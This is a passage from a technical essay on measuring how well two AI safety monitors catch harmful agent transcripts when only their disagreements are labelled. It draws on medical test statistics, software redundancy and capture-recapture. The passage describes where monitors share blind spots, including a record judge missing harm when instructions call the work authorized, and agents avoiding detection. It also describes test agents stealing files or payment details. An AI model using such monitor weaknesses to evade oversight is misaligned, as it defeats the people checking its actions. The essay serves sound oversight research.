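Mistakes in the retest make this much worse when infections are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are infected and the retest wrongly confirms infection in 5% of healthy people. The coin comes up heads for 4,950 healthy people, and the retest is positive for about 248 of them. The coin then appears to have detected about 298 of 338 infections, a sensitivity of 88%.

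*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the method usually makes a test look better than it is. The size of the error depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on the share of specimens that are abnormal. Having few abnormal specimens particularly affects the estimates of sensitivity and of the share of positive results that are correct, which for a monitor is its precision.

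### How large the bias is

Comparing a good new test with culture, without retesting, also gives wrong answers. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that would appear to be 67.1% because the reference method makes mistakes. They show that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but the higher estimates are sometimes closer to the truth.

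The table compares the coin with a good test. The good test detects 95 of the 100 infected people, including 19 of the 20 whom culture missed, and has no false positives. The retest makes no mistakes. The numbers are again invented.

| New test and culture | True sensitivity | Compared with culture | After retesting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coin toss; culture has no false positives | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
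| Good test; culture has no false positives | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Good test; culture has 5 false positives | 95.0% | 89.4% | 91.3% |

For the good test, discrepant analysis overstates sensitivity by one percentage point if culture has no false positives. If culture has 5 false positives, discrepant analysis understates sensitivity, but its estimate is still closer to the truth than one from a plain comparison with culture. It also corrects the good test's specificity, which is 100% but appears to be 97.9% when compared with culture.

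*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* found that the method's bias in specificity was small under conditions realistic for chlamydia testing, and generally smaller than the bias in a comparison with culture. The paper gives more qualified support to the method's sensitivity estimates, because their accuracy depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly less.

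Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected this defense of the specificity estimates and argued that the method can significantly overestimate a test's accuracy. Hadgu also objected to using a new test to help decide which patients count as infected, because that classification is then used to judge the test.

Both sides can be right about their own examples, because the bias depends heavily on how many infections both tests miss. In the table, the good test catches 95% of the infections that culture misses, so both tests miss only one. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the new test catches only 5 of the 11 sick patients whom the old test missed, so both tests miss six. After resolving the 9 disagreements and accepting the agreed results, researchers would report that the new test detected 45 of 46 sick patients, a sensitivity of 97.8%, although its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

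The defense of discrepant analysis is therefore weakest when the two tests tend to miss the same kinds of cases. Two monitors may do this, especially if they use the same underlying model or similar instructions.

### Discrepant analysis applied to A and B

Suppose the developer labels the 800 disagreements and assumes both monitors are right whenever they agree. All 400 transcripts that both flagged would count as unsafe and all 98,800 that both cleared would count as safe, so t would be 400 and s would be 0.

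| | Discrepant analysis | If t = 300 and s = 210 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's sensitivity | 87.8% | 55.0% |
| B's sensitivity | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| A's false-positive rate | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| B's false-positive rate | 0.44% | 0.54% |

The first column assumes that every case both monitors flagged is unsafe and every case both passed is safe. If the labels on the disagreements are correct, this assumption always gives the highest sensitivities and lowest false-positive rates that the 800 labels allow, because both monitors score better when more of the cases they both flagged are unsafe and worse when they both missed more unsafe cases.

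The assumption doesn't affect B's lead of 30 catches or its 170 extra false alarms. It is most harmful when a developer reports how safe a monitor is, because the developer could say that B misses only 6% of unsafe transcripts when it actually misses 40%.

The FDA reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 draft of its guidance on diagnostic tests. It found no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolving test, and advised against presenting the revised table. It also warned that repeating either original test on the disagreements gives no useful information about performance. A developer should therefore not use B to settle its own disagreements with A.

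Results from an imperfect resolving test can be useful if the developer knows how often the adjudicators make each kind of mistake, because the developer can then correct for those mistakes. In that case, the draft's claim that these results aren't useful either is too strict.

In its final guidance of 2007, the FDA advises researchers who have no reference standard to call their results agreement instead of accuracy. Even the percentage of agreement depends on which test is used as the baseline. For example, monitor B flags 57% of the transcripts that monitor A flags, but A flags 44% of those that B flags.

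For studies that can't check everyone, the guidance suggests checking all disagreements and a random sample of the agreed cases. It warns that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased results with this design.

### The same problem in a 2026 AI paper

AI researchers can make this mistake when they check an automated classifier against human labels. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) studied language models whose attempts to use a tool went unrecorded because the serving software didn't recognize the format of those attempts. They counted the attempts with a simple pattern-matching classifier and checked it by having a person label 98 model outputs without seeing the classifier's results.

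The person and the classifier agreed on 85 of the 98 outputs, or 86.7%. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, the classifier had found a tool call and the person had not. The researchers had the 13 outputs reviewed again, with the relevant passage shown on its own. After this review, 10 of the human labels changed to match the classifier's, and agreement rose to 96.9%.

Rechecking the 12 cases was reasonable. In 11 of them, the person had seen a block of code, concluded that the model was answering directly, and stopped before reaching the tool call. In the other, the labeling materials had cut off the output before the call. But the person could have made similar mistakes on the 85 outputs where they agreed with the classifier. Nobody reviewed those, so the procedure could only raise agreement or leave it unchanged.

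Wang and Sang identified the problem themselves and did not treat the higher figure as evidence of reliability. They had a second person label all the same outputs. A third person then settled the 15 outputs on which the classifier and the first two people did not all agree, following a rule fixed in advance. The third person disagreed with the classifier on 6 of them.

| Human labels | Agreement with the classifier | Precision of the classifier |
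|---|---:|---:|
| First review | 86.7% | 70% |
| After reviewing only the disagreements | 96.9% | 95% |
| After the third person's decisions | 93.9% | 90% |

The final labels are much better evidence, because two people read every output. But nobody rechecked the 83 outputs on which the classifier and both people agreed. If all three made the same mistake on one of those outputs, it would still count as a success for the classifier.

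A developer could easily repeat the first version of this process when evaluating a single monitor. If reviewers label a set of transcripts and then reconsider only the labels that differ from the monitor's verdicts, the monitor's measured accuracy can't fall.

### Borrowing the old model's error rates

In their study of heart recordings, Musgrove and colleagues took the old model's error rates from an earlier study rather than assuming that two models are right when they agree.

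The models were the second stage of a system for detecting atrial fibrillation. When an implanted heart monitor detects a possible episode, it sends a two-minute recording to a neural network, which removes false alarms before a clinician sees them. This is why more than 60% of the recordings showed fibrillation. It also means that the network's sensitivity was measured only on episodes the implant had already detected. Similarly, if an AI monitor reads only what an earlier filter passes on, its measured sensitivity doesn't account for cases the filter missed.

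Both models detect the same number of true cases where they agree, so the new model's sensitivity must be

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (lead in catches / all true cases).

The formula for specificity has the same form, with correctly cleared recordings in place of catches and recordings without fibrillation in place of true cases.

The researchers assumed that 2,645 of the 4,302 recordings showed fibrillation and 1,657 did not. The new model flagged 237 fewer recordings than the old one and, based on the published sensitivities, caught about 8 more true cases. It therefore raised about 245 fewer false alarms. Dividing 245 by 1,657 gives the gain of 14.8 percentage points over the old model's assumed specificity.

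| | Only disagreements labeled | Second dataset, fully labeled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recordings | 4,302 | 1,372 |
| Patients | 771 | 331 |
| Labels needed | 307 | 1,372 |
| Old model's sensitivity | 98.8% (assumed) | 99.4% |
| New model's sensitivity | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Old model's specificity | 72.7% (assumed) | 81.4% |
| New model's specificity | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Musgrove and colleagues point out how close the two estimates of the new model's specificity are. They differ by only 1.4 points. If the second dataset is a fair check on the first, this is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. The old model's assumed specificity was 8.7 points below the measured value, and the estimated gain was 7.3 points above the measured gain.

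The new model has higher specificity in both datasets, which was the purpose of the update. Its sensitivity is higher in one dataset and lower in the other, but the differences are only 0.3 points.

### Why the old model's specificity differed

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 72.7% and 81.4%, since the 95% interval around the second figure is 78.2% to 84.3%. The researchers acknowledge that a model's error rates can change with the data, and that experts' standards for labeling recordings can drift. The patients in the second dataset may also have had heart rhythms that were easier for the old model to classify.

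However, the intervals may be too narrow, because the 1,372 recordings came from only 331 patients and the researchers ignored this clustering to keep the illustration simple.

Counting the recordings that the old model flagged is another way to check the assumed rates, and it requires no labels. If the rates were right, the old model should have flagged about 3,066 of the 4,302 recordings, but it flagged 2,912. If the recordings were independent, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so at least one of the three borrowed numbers (the old model's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of recordings with fibrillation) was probably wrong for these patients.

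If only the old model's specificity was wrong, it would have to be about 82% to match the number of flags, which is close to the 81.4% in the second dataset. But adding the 14.8-point gain would put the new model's specificity at about 97%, far above the 88.9% that experts measured. If only the share with fibrillation was wrong, it would have to be about 56.5% instead of 61.5%. The old model's specificity could then still be 72.7%, and the new model's would be about 86%. Neither correction reproduces the results in the second dataset.

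A wrong assumption about the old model also can't explain why the gain was 14.8 points in one dataset and 7.5 in the other. The formula adds the gain to the old rate, so an error in the old rate shifts the new rate by the same amount and leaves the gain unchanged. The gain depends only on the 245 avoided false alarms and the number of recordings without fibrillation. Those 245 would equal 7.5 points only if about 3,270 of the 4,302 recordings were free of fibrillation, which is hard to believe when both models flagged 2,640. The models probably differed less on the second group of patients, although a change in how experts labeled borderline recordings could have contributed.

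### How well borrowed rates would work for monitors

Musgrove and colleagues' interval for the new model's specificity, 83.9% to 92.0%, accounts for uncertainty about how common fibrillation is, but not about the old model's specificity, which they took to be 72.7%. In one simulation, they assumed that 61.5% of cases were positive while the true share ranged from 10% to 90%. The method worked best when the assumed share exceeded the true share by no more than 10 points. When the true share was higher than assumed, the intervals became much less reliable. They did not test what happens when the assumed error rates for the old model are wrong.

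The formula also needs the total number of true cases, and developers usually know much less about how common unsafe transcripts are.

The FDA accepts error rates taken from earlier studies only "in rare circumstances", for example when those studies have firmly established the rates in similar patients. A monitor's past error rates may not meet that standard if the agents it watches have changed since the developer measured those rates.

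Borrowing a figure works better after reviewers have read every transcript that either monitor flagged, because the developer then needs only A's sensitivity and not the total number of unsafe transcripts. A caught 330 unsafe transcripts. If an earlier audit found that A catches 55% of them, the batch contains about 600, of which neither monitor caught about 210, and B's sensitivity is 60%. The extra reading covers only the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged, whereas the heart study would have needed labels for the 2,640 recordings that both models flagged.

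Reviewers can also use the labels to detect a borrowed sensitivity that is too high. Suppose A caught 90% of unsafe transcripts in tests with synthetic attacks. If its sensitivity were the same on real traffic, the batch would contain about 367 unsafe transcripts, but the reviewers have already found 390, so A's sensitivity on this batch can't be above 84.6%. A borrowed sensitivity of 80% would pass this check and imply only about 22 shared misses, even if the true number was 210.

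## Fully labeled experiments: how often two monitors miss the same case

In some experiments, researchers know the correct answer for every case, so they can count the cases that both systems got wrong. A developer who labels only the disagreements never sees these shared misses. Most of these experiments tested ordinary computer programs or AI judges, which are language models that grade answers or decide whether an agent did harm.

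### From correlation to shared misses

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two monitors' false-negative rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses on unsafe cases. It is 0 if the monitors miss cases independently and positive if they miss the same cases more often than that. The share of unsafe cases that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance between the two monitors is the share of cases that both miss minus p₁p₂. Correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is the square root in the formula.

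Suppose A misses 10% of unsafe cases and B misses 5%. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 0.5% of unsafe cases. The overlap can be at most 5%, when A misses every case that B misses. The correlation between their misses is then 0.69, the highest possible at these miss rates. It can't reach 1 because monitors with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same cases.

The table shows results for 1,000 unsafe cases at three levels of correlation. The last column is McNemar's chi-square for B's lead in catches.

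| ρ | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Disagreements | Chi-square |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 45 | 140 | 17.9 |
| 0.31 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 25.0 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50.0 |

As the correlation rises, reviewers have fewer disagreements to label and see fewer of the errors. B's lead stays at 50 catches but becomes more statistically significant, because there are fewer cases that only A catches. In the last row, B is right every time the monitors disagree on an unsafe case. A developer might conclude that B misses almost nothing, although it misses as many cases as in the first row.

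### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. Supporters argued that having several versions also made testing cheaper, because engineers could run two of them on many inputs and accept every output on which the two agreed. Discrepant analysis of medical tests relies on the same assumption, that two systems rarely make the same mistake.

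*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers ran each program on a million random tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

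Six of the programs never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students often made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. The shared faults the researchers analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities, so they weren't just due to one school's teaching.

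Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should be expected. In their model, each input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all programs that might have been written for the task that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

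(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Independence would give only the first term. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input that comes up is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 90% of unsafe transcripts are easy and 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. If the two monitors err independently within each group, they miss the same transcript 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.25.

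The problem grows as difficulty varies more, but the variance of difficulty is hard to measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats the model as essentially conceptual. The model explains why shared failures happen, but it doesn't give a developer a value for ρ.

Designing the monitors differently can reduce the misses they share. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the difficulty of an input to depend on how a program was developed. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the input's difficulties under two development methods, which can be negative. If B caught all of the hard transcripts in the example and missed one in nine of the easy ones, it would still miss 10% overall, but both monitors would miss only 0.5% of transcripts, half the rate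 expected if their misses were independent.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project on nuclear reactor protection software in which a fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and a fault in another could only produce a wrong 0, so the two faults never caused failures together. Other pairs of faults in the same project caused failures together far more often than chance would predict.

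Bishop also reports criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment, mainly for using students instead of professionals, and suggests that their task may have been close to a worst case. The task combined many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition could affect the result only when all the others were false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Later teams with better specifications and more testing shared fewer faults. Knight and Leveson didn't claim that their result would hold for other programs.

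Some monitors also have this "or" structure, because they flag a transcript if any step looks harmful. Overlooking one harmful step then matters only when no other step looks suspicious. Two such monitors will tend to miss the same transcripts, those with a single sign of harm.

Another common cause of shared faults was the specification that all the teams worked from. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, problems with the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found during development but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. For monitors, the equivalent is the written definition of unsafe behavior. If A's and B's instructions both omit some kind of harm, both may clear it, and comparing A with B won't reveal the omission.

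### One judge for the record and one for the result

Two monitors that read the same transcript can also be misled by the same omission. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tests how much it helps to give a second judge different evidence. The "record judge" reads the agent's instructions, actions and final message. The "state judge" uses read-only tools to inspect what the agent left behind, such as files, screens and browser data, and never sees the agent's account of what it did. Within each environment, both judges use the same language model and definition of harm.

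The cases come from three environments. In two of them, the agent has instructions to do harm, such as stealing files from a computer or payment details from a browser, and an independent check of the files or browser data shows whether it succeeded. The third, OS-Harm, has 150 recorded computer tasks that people labeled. The tasks include deliberate misuse by the user, malicious instructions hidden in documents or websites, and mistakes by the agent.

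There were 127 real harms on which both judges gave a verdict.

| Environment | Harms | Both caught | Only state judge | Only record judge | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the record judge 60%. Flagging a case whenever either judge did would have caught 86%. Both judges missed the remaining 14%.

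Calculated from these counts, the correlation between their misses is 0.26 overall. It is 0.22 for the file system and 0.12 for the browser, but those figures are based on only three shared misses and one shared miss, respectively. On OS-Harm it is 0.49. The two judges shared 14 misses there, while independent judges with the same miss rates would have shared about 7.

Which judge is better depends on the environment. In the file system, the state judge caught 89% of harms and the record judge caught 68%. In the browser, the figures were 95% and 23%. On OS-Harm, the record judge was slightly ahead, with 67% to the state judge's 64%. That 8–6 split could easily be chance (p = 0.79), but the state judge clearly no longer had a large advantage. A developer who looked only at the 33–10 split across all three environments would have missed this difference between them.

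The labels may have contributed to this pattern. In the file system and the browser, they came from an independent check of the resulting state, which is also what the state judge reads. On OS-Harm, people labeled each case from the agent's record. So each judge did better where the labels came from the kind of evidence it reads.

Still, many of the disagreements are easy to explain. The record judge often missed harm when the agent acted in a slightly different way, for example by copying a stolen file to an unusual folder. In one browser case the agent replaced the user's payment card with a fake one, which looked like an ordinary write in the record. Eight of the ten harms that only the record judge caught were on OS-Harm, where the agent did harm by obeying a bad instruction and the final state was unchanged.

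Some of the cases both judges missed would be hard for almost any monitor to catch. In one, the agent's
 keystroke-recording program had not yet shown any effects when the state judge looked. In another, the agent had deleted files, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The record judge also missed the harm in that case, although the record contained the delete command.

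At least one label is also doubtful. In a file-system case that only the record judge is credited with catching, the supposed damage seems to have been there before the agent started.

### False alarms, and what the disagreements would have shown

OS-Harm is the main source of evidence on false alarms, because the file-system set had only one harmless case. Neither judge raised a false alarm on the browser cases, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless ones.

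| 86 harmless OS-Harm cases | State judge flags | State judge clears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Record judge flags | 5 | 1 |
| Record judge clears | 9 | 71 |

The judges' false alarms are also correlated. The record judge raised 6 and the state judge raised 14, with 5 in common. If the false alarms were independent, we would expect about one in common. Flagging a case whenever either judge did would have raised 15 false alarms.

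People labeled all of OS-Harm, so we can check what a developer would have learned by labeling only the disagreements. The judges disagreed on 24 of the 147 cases where both gave a verdict. From labels on those 24, the developer would have correctly concluded that the record judge is better on both kinds of error in this set, since it catches 2 more harms and raises 8 fewer false alarms.

However, if the developer had assumed that the judges were right whenever they agreed, it would have greatly underestimated how many harms they miss. The record judge would have appeared to catch 46 of 52 harms, or 88%, when it actually caught 41 of 61, or 67%. The state judge's sensitivity would have appeared to be 85%, when it was actually 64%.

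Setia and colleagues also tested a third judge, which had both the agent's record and the tools for inspecting the result. Developers often build a replacement monitor in a similar way, by giving the current one more information.

| OS-Harm, 61 harms | Harms on which they disagree | Shared misses | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Record judge and state judge | 14 | 14 | 0.49 |
| Record judge and judge with both | 7 | 16 | 0.74 |

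The judge with both kinds of evidence agreed with the record judge more often and shared more of its misses. A developer would have had half as many harmful disagreements to label, and so would have seen fewer of the judges' mistakes. The increase in shared misses is only two cases, but a plausible reason is that the combined judge investigated less once it had the agent's account. It made an average of 7.4 evidence-gathering tool calls per case, compared with the state judge's 18.5.

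These correlations are imprecise. With only 61 harms, the figure of 0.49 could be off by about 0.2. The researchers also ran each judge only once per case, so they didn't check whether its verdicts were stable. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of a DeepSeek model on half of OS-Harm, the record and state judges both missed 5 of 30 harms, which gives a correlation of only 0.14.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

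Building B on another company's model may not prevent shared misses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

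Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't be used as ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong. A monitor that can only flag or clear a case has only one possible wrong answer, so two monitors that are both wrong about a case always agree.

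Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to correlation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. This correction matters because accurate models often agree simply by being right. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Stronger monitors may therefore miss fewer cases but share a larger fraction of their misses.

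They also found that all nine AI judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. This is a problem for developers that use AI adjudicators.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. Nine models from seven companies served as judges, reading pairs of sentences and deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

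Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula like the one for clustered disagreements. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges would never bring the total above about 2.6.

All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these they all gave the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. On the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers. Monitors that only flag or clear have just one possible wrong answer per item, so all 51 would have been unanimous.

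Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Many of the items were ambiguous, but how much people disagreed about an item accounted for at most about a third of the AI panel's shortfall relative to independent judges. A developer therefore can't expect to find most shared misses by looking for transcripts that people find difficult.

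Changing how a judge works may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds graded material such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against fixed criteria. The ordinary models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are much more recent than most of the models in the other studies.

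The researchers took each decision model's most confident errors and checked how often three language models made the same ones. The language models repeated 96% of the errors made by Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, and 86.5% of those made by Perplexity's Decider. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

These rates probably overstate the problem for monitors because the sample contains only the most confident errors, mostly on criteria with several possible ratings. Where Jev's confident errors had several human raters, those raters had also disagreed about most of them, so some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. On yes-or-no criteria for health advice, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%. On one set of essays, they repeated no more of its errors than expected.

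The result still matters for monitoring systems in which a cheap first stage passes only uncertain cases to a stronger model. If the first stage is confidently wrong, the case never reaches the stronger model, which might well have made the same mistake. Combining decision models with language models in this way cut costs but improved accuracy only slightly. When the second stage was one of the vendors' cheaper, faster language models, the gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 percentage points.

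Shared training data may explain some of this, because the Decider's creators trained it on labels from a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. But Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't separate this from other explanations, such as human raters following conventions missing from the written criteria.

### From AI judges to deployed monitors

None of these experiments compared two monitors on a company's real traffic. Setia and colleagues came closest because their judges looked for harm by agents, but more than half of the cases on which both judges gave a verdict were harmful. They also don't propose the state judge for live monitoring, because running it continuously would be expensive and its verdicts vary between runs.

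The correlation on real traffic could be lower or higher, and Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests it depends on the mix of cases. If a test set contains only blatant attacks, all may be about equally easy to catch, and the monitors' few misses will show little correlation. Adding subtle cases makes difficulty vary more, so the same two monitors will share more misses than independence predicts. A low correlation on synthetic attacks is therefore weak evidence of a low correlation in deployment.

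Agents that try to avoid detection could cause two monitors to miss the same case more often, because monitors that read the same record may be fooled by the same tricks. Setia and colleagues kept a harmful command the same and changed only the surrounding instructions. The record judge caught 4 of 6 cases with neutral instructions but only 1 of 6 when the instructions described the work as authorized. The state judge caught all 6 both times. The record judge's drop could be chance (p = 0.24), but an agent or user can easily add such language.

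The number of unsafe transcripts that A and B would both have missed depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose again that 300 of the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged are unsafe. The table shows the number missed by both, calculated using the correlations from Setia and colleagues' experiment.

| Assumed correlation | Where it comes from | Shared misses | B's sensitivity |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
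| 0 | Independent errors | 6 | 91% |
| 0.26 | Record and state judges, all environments | 27 | 86% |
| 0.49 | Record and state judges, OS-Harm | about 70 | 78% |
| 0.74 | Record judge and judge with both, OS-Harm | about 290 | 53% |

The reviewers' labels are the same in every row. The number of shared misses grows faster as the correlation rises. At 0.80 there would be about 590, and at 0.87 nearly all of the 98,800 agreed-clear transcripts could be unsafe. The uncertainty range for the OS-Harm figure, roughly 0.3 to 0.7, corresponds to about 30 to 210 shared misses. Methods that estimate this number without reading the agreed-clear transcripts, such as capture-recapture, therefore depend heavily on the assumed correlation.

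## Estimating shared misses without labeling the cases both monitors cleared

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, gives an estimate of how many fish nobody caught. A developer can treat A's catches as one batch and B's as the other to estimate s without reading any of the 98,800 transcripts that both monitors cleared.

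### Capture-recapture

Suppose again that reviewers have read every flagged transcript and that 300 of the 400 that both monitors flagged are unsafe. A caught 330 unsafe transcripts, and B caught 300 of those, or 90.9%. If B also catches 90.9% of the unsafe transcripts that A missed, that is B's overall sensitivity. B caught 360 in total, so the batch contains 360/0.909, or 396. The reviewers have found 390 of them, which leaves 6 shared misses. The general formula is

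s ≈ (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both,

which here is 30 × 60 / 300 = 6.

Labels on the disagreements aren't enough, because they don't determine the denominator, t. With only those 800 labels, the estimate is 1,800/t, which is 4.5 if t is 400 and 180 if t is 10. A developer with no labels would do worse, because applying the formula to the raw flags means counting every false alarm as a catch, which gives 300 × 500 / 400 = 375.

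Goldberg and Wittes (1978), in *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, developed the method for screening programs that don't follow up people who test negative. They applied it to breast cancer screening, where four rounds of examinations and long-term follow-up of everyone screened supported it. Walter (1999), in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, and Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, also study two tests where doctors check for the disease only in people with a positive result.

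Walter and Irwig (1988) report in their review, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, that Goldberg and Wittes assumed neither test gave false positives. A developer doesn't need that assumption, because reviewers have removed the false alarms. But Goldberg and Wittes also had to assume that the two detection methods were independent, which is more plausible for mammography and physical examination than for two language models reading the same transcript.

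The usual confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. For A and B, a standard 95% interval for s runs from 0.5 to 11.5, and it would be the same even if the monitors shared 210 misses.

### Checking the formula against known shared misses

In the experiment by Setia and colleagues, one judge read an agent's record and another inspected the files the agent left behind. The experiment provides a test of the formula because the harms that both judges missed are known.

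| Environment | Predicted shared misses | Actual shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| File system | 0.8 | 3 |
| Browser | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 1.5 | 14 |
| All harms together | 5 | 18 |

The prediction is too low in every row. On OS-Harm, it would put the record judge's sensitivity at 85% instead of the true 67%. The 95% intervals don't correct this, since their upper limits are only about 4 shared misses on OS-Harm and 11 overall.

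Splitting the cases by environment makes the total worse here, although splitting cases into similar groups often improves this kind of estimate. The three separate predictions add up to only about 2. The record judge did worst in the browser, where the state judge did best, so combining the environments made the judges' errors look more independent than they were within each one.

The formula underestimates shared misses whenever the two monitors' misses are positively correlated, because it estimates B's sensitivity from the transcripts that A caught, which are easier than average. In the earlier example, each monitor missed 5% of easy transcripts and 55% of hard ones. Of every 1,000 unsafe transcripts, both catch about 832, mostly easy ones, and each catches about 68 that the other misses. The formula estimates only 5 or 6 shared misses from these counts, but both monitors miss about 32,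 nearly all of them hard.

If neither monitor ever flags a kind of harm, the estimate is the same whether the batch contains ten transcripts with that harm or a thousand.

A developer can guess how strongly the monitors' misses are correlated instead of assuming they are independent. Among the unsafe transcripts that A caught, B missed 30 and caught 300, so the odds of a miss by B were 1 to 10. Capture-recapture assumes the same odds among those that A missed. If the odds there are *k* times as high, where *k* is called the odds ratio, s is 6*k*. The odds ratio was 3.6 for Setia and colleagues' judges overall and 9.6 on OS-Harm, which would make s about 22 or 58 for A and B. An s of 210 would require a *k* of 35. The developer can't tell from the labels on flagged transcripts which value is right.

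Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that the accuracy of capture-recapture estimates depends heavily on which sources are combined. Theodoro ran AI agents' recorded sessions through a system whose logging sometimes failed, then used capture-recapture to estimate the total number of actions. Combining the activity logs with a record of the system's final state produced 95% intervals that contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only two activity logs, which both lost records in the same outage, the intervals contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average.

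In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were only a fifth more likely to lose actions if they left no trace in the final state. The intervals then contained the true value just 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that a developer has to check the method's assumptions by examining how the logs work, because the failure can't be detected from the estimate.

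Theodoro's results support comparing monitors that read different evidence. Setia and colleagues' judges also did, but the formula still accounted for fewer than a third of their shared misses. An outage affects actions more or less regardless of what they are, whereas a monitor's misses depend on what the agent did.

### Latent-class models

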